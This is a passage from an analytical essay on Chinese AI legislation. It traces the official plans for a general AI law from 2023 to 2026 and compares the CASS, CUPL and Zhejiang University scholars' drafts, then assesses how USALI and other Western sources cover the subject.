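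The digest included the Supreme People's Court's first guidance on AI disputes in September 2026, but the headline does not indicate how much the court left open. According to MLex's *China top court issues first AI dispute guidelines, leaves copyright questions open* (2026), the 24 articles clarify fault, platform liability and burdens of proof but do not settle whether training a model on copyrighted works is infringement. Zhang had criticised the same gap in the Interim Measures three years earlier. The blog Supreme People's Court Monitor, in *Supreme People's Court's AI Policy Document*, classes the text as a policy document, which is consistent with the term "guidance".

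The digest also covers individual cases that surveys of AI regulation tend to skip. In July 2026 a Shanghai court dismissed a suit for 5.1 billion yuan (about $700 million) in which Shanghai Xiaoi Robot Technology accused Apple of infringing its 2004 patent on a "chatbot system" with Siri. According to USALI, the court dismissed the suit because Siri lacked two features that the patent claimed, one of them communication through a messaging platform.

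Other technology items have no stated link to AI. In autumn 2026 the headlines reported that Chinese police had gained wider powers to inspect companies' cybersecurity remotely, and that the labour ministry had proposed wage and other protections for gig workers. The digest's other sections give context for the gig-worker proposal. In July 2026 Hong Kong proposed work-injury compensation for delivery workers, and a Seoul court recognised a food delivery rider as an employee, partly because the platform effectively set the rider's pay.

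Few sources on Chinese AI rules let readers compare them with Japan's, as USALI's weekly digest does. In the week that Reuters described Beijing's talks on restricting access to Chinese models, USALI also reported that Japan had revised its privacy law to let businesses use personal data for AI development without consent. A week later, Japan's parliament passed a law with a labelling rule for AI-made images and videos in elections. Most of the law takes effect in March 2027, eighteen months after China's much broader labelling requirement.

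## The proposed AI law and the institute's place among Western analysts

Since 2023 the Chinese government has promised a general AI law, which would rank above the agency rules now in force and could carry far heavier penalties. In November 2026 officials were still promising to speed up the work. Academics have written their own drafts, which have no legal force, and much Western commentary on the future law is about these drafts.

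### The official plans, 2023 to 2026

The State Council announced in May 2023 that it would work towards an AI law, according to DigiChina's *Forum* (2023), a set of short commentaries from a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy. The newsletter Geopolitechs (2024) reported that the council's 2024 plan again listed a draft AI law among the bills to prepare for the Standing Committee.

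In July 2024 Wang Hongyu, who headed the research office of the Standing Committee's Legislative Affairs Commission, explained at a conference in Beijing why the legislature was in no hurry to pass a general AI law. He said China could lose its competitive position by worrying too much about safety, and cited Britain's Red Flag Act of 1865, which required someone to walk ahead of every motor vehicle. He proposed that courts and officials first extend existing laws to cover new problems, such as the use of copyrighted works in training. Local governments or the State Council would regulate particular uses, such as connected cars, and short laws or amendments would deal with urgent problems. A general law would cover only the questions common to all AI. Geopolitechs concluded that China would not pass one for at least two or three years, and so far it has not.

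The bill disappeared from the cabinet's agenda in 2025. The State Council's *《国务院2025年度立法工作计划》明确的立法项目及负责起草的单位* (2025) lists 16 bills to submit to the legislature and 25 to prepare, and none is an AI law. But the legislature kept the subject in its plans. BABL AI's *China’s National People’s Congress Proposes Comprehensive AI Law to Support National Development* lists an AI law among the preliminary projects in the Standing Committee's 2025 plan. Geopolitechs' *China’s AI Law* noted that the official newspaper Legal Daily ran a front-page report in June on deputies who wanted such a law. The deputies had made little progress by the end of the year. Changhao, in *Updates on NPC Delegates' 2025 Legislative Proposals*, a special issue of the NPC Observer newsletter, found no meaningful news of the AI law in the legislature's committee reports.

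The staged approach, by contrast, was producing results. In October 2025 the Standing Committee reviewed a draft amendment to the Cybersecurity Law that promised state support for AI research and infrastructure, as well as better ethical standards and risk monitoring, according to Xinhua's *China weighs draft amendment to cybersecurity law* (2025). In August 2026 the committee took up a revised Road Traffic Safety Law with a chapter on autonomous vehicles, which Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) mentions among a dozen other bills. The State Council's 2025 list had included that revision but not the AI law.

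The general law returned to the agenda in 2026. In March the justice minister, He Rong, promised faster research on AI legislation, according to Xinhua's *China to accelerate legislative research on AI, low-altitude economy* (2026). On 11 May the State Council and the Standing Committee both published plans that mentioned the law. The State Council said it would accelerate comprehensive AI legislation, along with rules on data, computing power and algorithms, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026). The Standing Committee made a weaker commitment. Under its plan, quoted in the Legal Daily interview *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法 专家建议* (2026), "relevant parties" would research and draft the legislation, and the committee would schedule a review if circumstances allowed.

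Both plans refer to legislation on the "healthy development" of AI rather than an "AI Law", which leaves its form open. In July, however, a spokesman for the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, said the government would speed up "the AI law", according to TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程*. On 3 November another NDRC official promised faster work on "foundational, comprehensive" legislation. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported the promise and noted that China still had no dedicated national AI law. Three days later the Standing Committee ratified the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization and adopted a law on Antarctic activities, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026).

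Some Chinese scholars defend this order of work. China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026) contains English excerpts from the Legal Daily interview with Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS) and one other person. It argues that AI's uses differ so much that a single law risks being too general, while separate rules can be precise. Zhi's priorities for the next three to five years include clear rules on training data and moving algorithm registration and security assessments from agency rules into higher-ranking law. This timetable suggests he does not expect a complete code soon.

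### The scholars' drafts

A team led by Zhou Hui at CASS, a state research institute, published version 1.0 of its Model AI Law in August 2023 as a reference for legislators. Such drafts sometimes feed directly into legislation, but DigiChina's editor, Graham Webster, recalled that a personal information law drafted by CASS scholars in 2005 did not. They wrote it at a government office's request, but the project stalled for years, and little of their text is visible in the law that took effect in 2021.

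The model law's main device is a negative list. A company would need a permit to develop or offer anything on the list, and would only have to register anything else. A new National AI Office would write the list and update it periodically, weighing AI's economic importance against the harm that attacks or misuse could cause. The draft gives no examples of what belongs on the list. Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, wrote in the DigiChina forum that the balance between safety and innovation would depend on the list's exact contents. In DigiChina's *Translation* (2023), the office must publish the list at least six months before the law takes effect, so the legislature could pass the law without having seen the list.

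The office would also take over the CAC's current leading role. Article 12 makes the office responsible for both developing and managing AI, so Zhang's argument that the Chinese state is too invested in AI companies to regulate them strictly would then apply to a single agency.

A second group, led by Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law, published a rival draft in March 2024. It has no negative list and reserves its stricter duties for "critical AI". *Artificial Intelligence “Law(s)” in China*, by Wang, Zhu and colleagues, describes the CASS model as centralised and precautionary, and the 2024 draft as flexible and tiered. At least four of the paper's five authors have the same names as contributors to a later version of the CASS model. If they are the same people, their description is more convincing because they were not promoting their own side's draft.

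The drafts differ most clearly on copyright. Version 1.0 of the CASS model tells developers to respect intellectual property but leaves open whether they need permission to train on protected works. The 2024 draft allows such training in most cases and also protects content that people make with AI's help, according to the summary in *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, a translation from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Chinese courts and regulators have yet to settle the question.

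The CASS model puts the burden of proof on companies in liability cases. A developer or provider that has neglected its legal duties must pay compensation if its AI system infringes someone's rights, unless it can prove that it was not at fault. The 2024 draft sets out situations in which developers, providers or users are liable for misuse.

The CASS team has since moved closer to industry's position. *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, June 2025) keeps the negative list but adds a "safe harbour" that limits liability for generative AI. It also proposes tax incentives for small companies, support for open-source software and protection for whistleblowers. The CAC had softened its generative AI rules in much the same way two years earlier.

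The newest proposal came from Zhejiang University on 24 September 2026. Its drafters visited more than 20 AI and internet companies and cut the text from 174 articles to 99. Sun Xiaoxia, who presented the theory behind it, says that AI's risks come from a mismatch between how much a system can do by itself, how reliable its judgement is, and what task people give it. The draft grades the first two on four levels and the third on three. Sun's example is medical imaging, where a system may read large numbers of scans quickly but should not have sole charge of the difficult cases. He told 红星新闻 in *浙大版人工智能法专家建议稿发布 对话孙笑侠* (2026) that the team had not yet worked out how to test reliability of judgement, or how large a gap would count as a mismatch. These omissions are serious because the rest of the scheme depends on those measurements.

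Scholars interviewed for Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026) say the draft also addresses companies' complaints about duplicated compliance work, too many approvals before launch and heavy burdens on small businesses.

### How the drafts would treat a large general-purpose model

If a company in Hangzhou trained a large language model, the Interim Measures would not apply until the company offered it to the public as a chatbot.

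Version 1.0 of the CASS model would apply much earlier if such models were on the negative list:

- The company would need a permit before starting research. Its head would have to be a Chinese citizen, and it would have to show that it had safety staff, an ethics review system and an emergency plan.
- The office would check the application within 10 working days and normally decide within 45 days of accepting it, with a possible 10-day extension.
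- If an upgrade changed the model's risks, the company would have to apply again. Developers release new versions every few months, so this could be the heaviest burden of all.
- Working without a permit could cost up to 4% of the previous year's revenue.

If such models were not on the list, the company would register within 10 working days after launch, though it would still have to complete any safety assessments that other rules required. Article 43 would apply in both cases. It would require developers of foundation models, large models that others can adapt to many uses, to set up a monitoring body made up mainly of outsiders and publish a yearly social responsibility report. They would also have to stop providing the model to companies that use it and seriously break the law.

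Serious breaches of these duties could bring a fine of 50 million yuan (about $7 million) or 4% of revenue, far above the fines in the 2026 rules on human-like AI. In the English text, the penalty for working without a permit mistakenly refers to Article 32, which lets members of the public ask the regulator questions, instead of Article 24, which contains the ban. Either the drafters or the translators made the mistake.

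Under the 2024 draft, the company's main question would be whether its model counted as critical AI and so faced stricter duties than the ordinary ones. Either way, the company could train on most copyrighted material, which for a language model may matter more than an easier permit.

The Zhejiang draft would require assessing a particular version of the model for a particular use and setting. The same model might pass the assessment for summarising meetings but fail it for diagnosing patients. This is sensible for a hospital buying a diagnostic tool, but harder to apply to the company in Hangzhou, which cannot know everything its customers will ask the chatbot to do.

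### Translators, commentators and researchers

Most English-speaking readers depend on translators, whose choices affect how strict a draft seems. Concordia AI organised the translation of the CASS model, and DigiChina published it with a warning that DigiChina's editors had not checked it for accuracy. That version mostly uses "should" for what companies have to do. CSET translates *yingdang*, the usual Chinese legal term for a duty, as "shall" and prints the characters beside it. A reader who compared the two drafts in English might mistake the CASS model's requirements for advice, though the model sets fines for breaching them.

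CSET also notes that the phrase it translates as "within the PRC" refers only to mainland China. The law would therefore apply to a developer in Hong Kong or Taiwan only if the developer's work might affect interests on the mainland. But CSET introduces the text as "a preliminary draft of China's proposed AI Law", which makes an academic proposal sound official.

For rules already in force, the usual English source is China Law Translate, a website founded by Jeremy Daum of Yale Law School's Paul Tsai China Center. Wang and colleagues cite it for five texts, including the rules on algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI. DigiChina did its own translation of the April 2023 draft of the Interim Measures but linked to Daum's site for the final version.

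DigiChina published a forum with comments from six people on 23 August 2023, the same month the CASS model law appeared. One of the six, Zhou, had also helped edit the translation. He drew attention to the duties on foundation models and the requirement for human control, which he saw as signs of some agreement between Chinese and foreign experts about the dangers of advanced AI. These provisions are a natural focus for someone from an AI safety organisation, but they are a small part of a law that is mostly about permits, paperwork and industrial support.

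Sheehan's research at Carnegie on how rules are written goes deeper than a forum comment but takes longer. NPC Observer and Geopolitechs are faster, and both were useful on the AI law because they report on the legislature's procedures and officials' speeches. Of these, the University of Cologne's European Chinese Law Research Hub most resembles USALI Perspectives. It publishes short summaries of academic papers, including Zhang's.

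| Source | Work on Chinese AI rules | Form and frequency | Likely readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DigiChina | Translations; expert comments on the CASS model | One forum on the CASS model, within weeks of its release | Technology policy specialists |
| Concordia AI | Full translation of the CASS model, version 1.0 | A single long document | People working on AI safety |
| CSET | Full translation of the 2024 draft | A single document with translators' notes | Policymakers and security researchers |
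| Carnegie | Research on how China makes its rules | Long papers, at intervals | Policymakers |
| China Law Translate | Translations of rules and official drafts | Continuing | Lawyers and researchers |
| European Chinese Law Research Hub | Summaries of academic papers | Short posts | Academics |
| USALI | Zhang's lectures; news summaries; essays on related subjects | Weekly digest, with occasional talks and essays | General readers and lawyers interested in Asia |

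### Where USALI fits

USALI does not appear to have published an analysis of any of the scholars' drafts, although an old digest may well mention one. It also does not seem to have an AI programme or to translate AI rules regularly, so anyone who needs the text or a close reading of a Chinese rule has to look elsewhere.

At NYU, technology law is more the field of the Guarini Institute for Global Legal Studies than of USALI. Guarini's writing on the Interim Measures is not USALI's work, though the two centres are easy to confuse because they hold joint events.

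USALI's advantage over the other organisations in the table is its range. They concentrate on China or on technology, while USALI's digest also follows the law of China's neighbours. USALI can also give a scholar such as Zhang an audience of lawyers who do not otherwise follow AI.

Its staff also know parts of the law that AI specialists tend to pass over. Under the CASS model, the government must give a company written reasons for refusing it a permit, but the result of a national security review is final. Article 69 would let prosecutors drop a criminal case, or decide against an arrest, if the company had reformed its compliance system. How Chinese prosecutors use this discretion is a question for specialists in criminal procedure, the field in which Cohen made his name, and it may soon be a practical one. China Daily's *Legal system must keep pace with AI growth* (2026) reports that a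 senior official of the Supreme People's Procuratorate said at a forum in Wuzhen in November 2026 that prosecutors would help develop the AI law.
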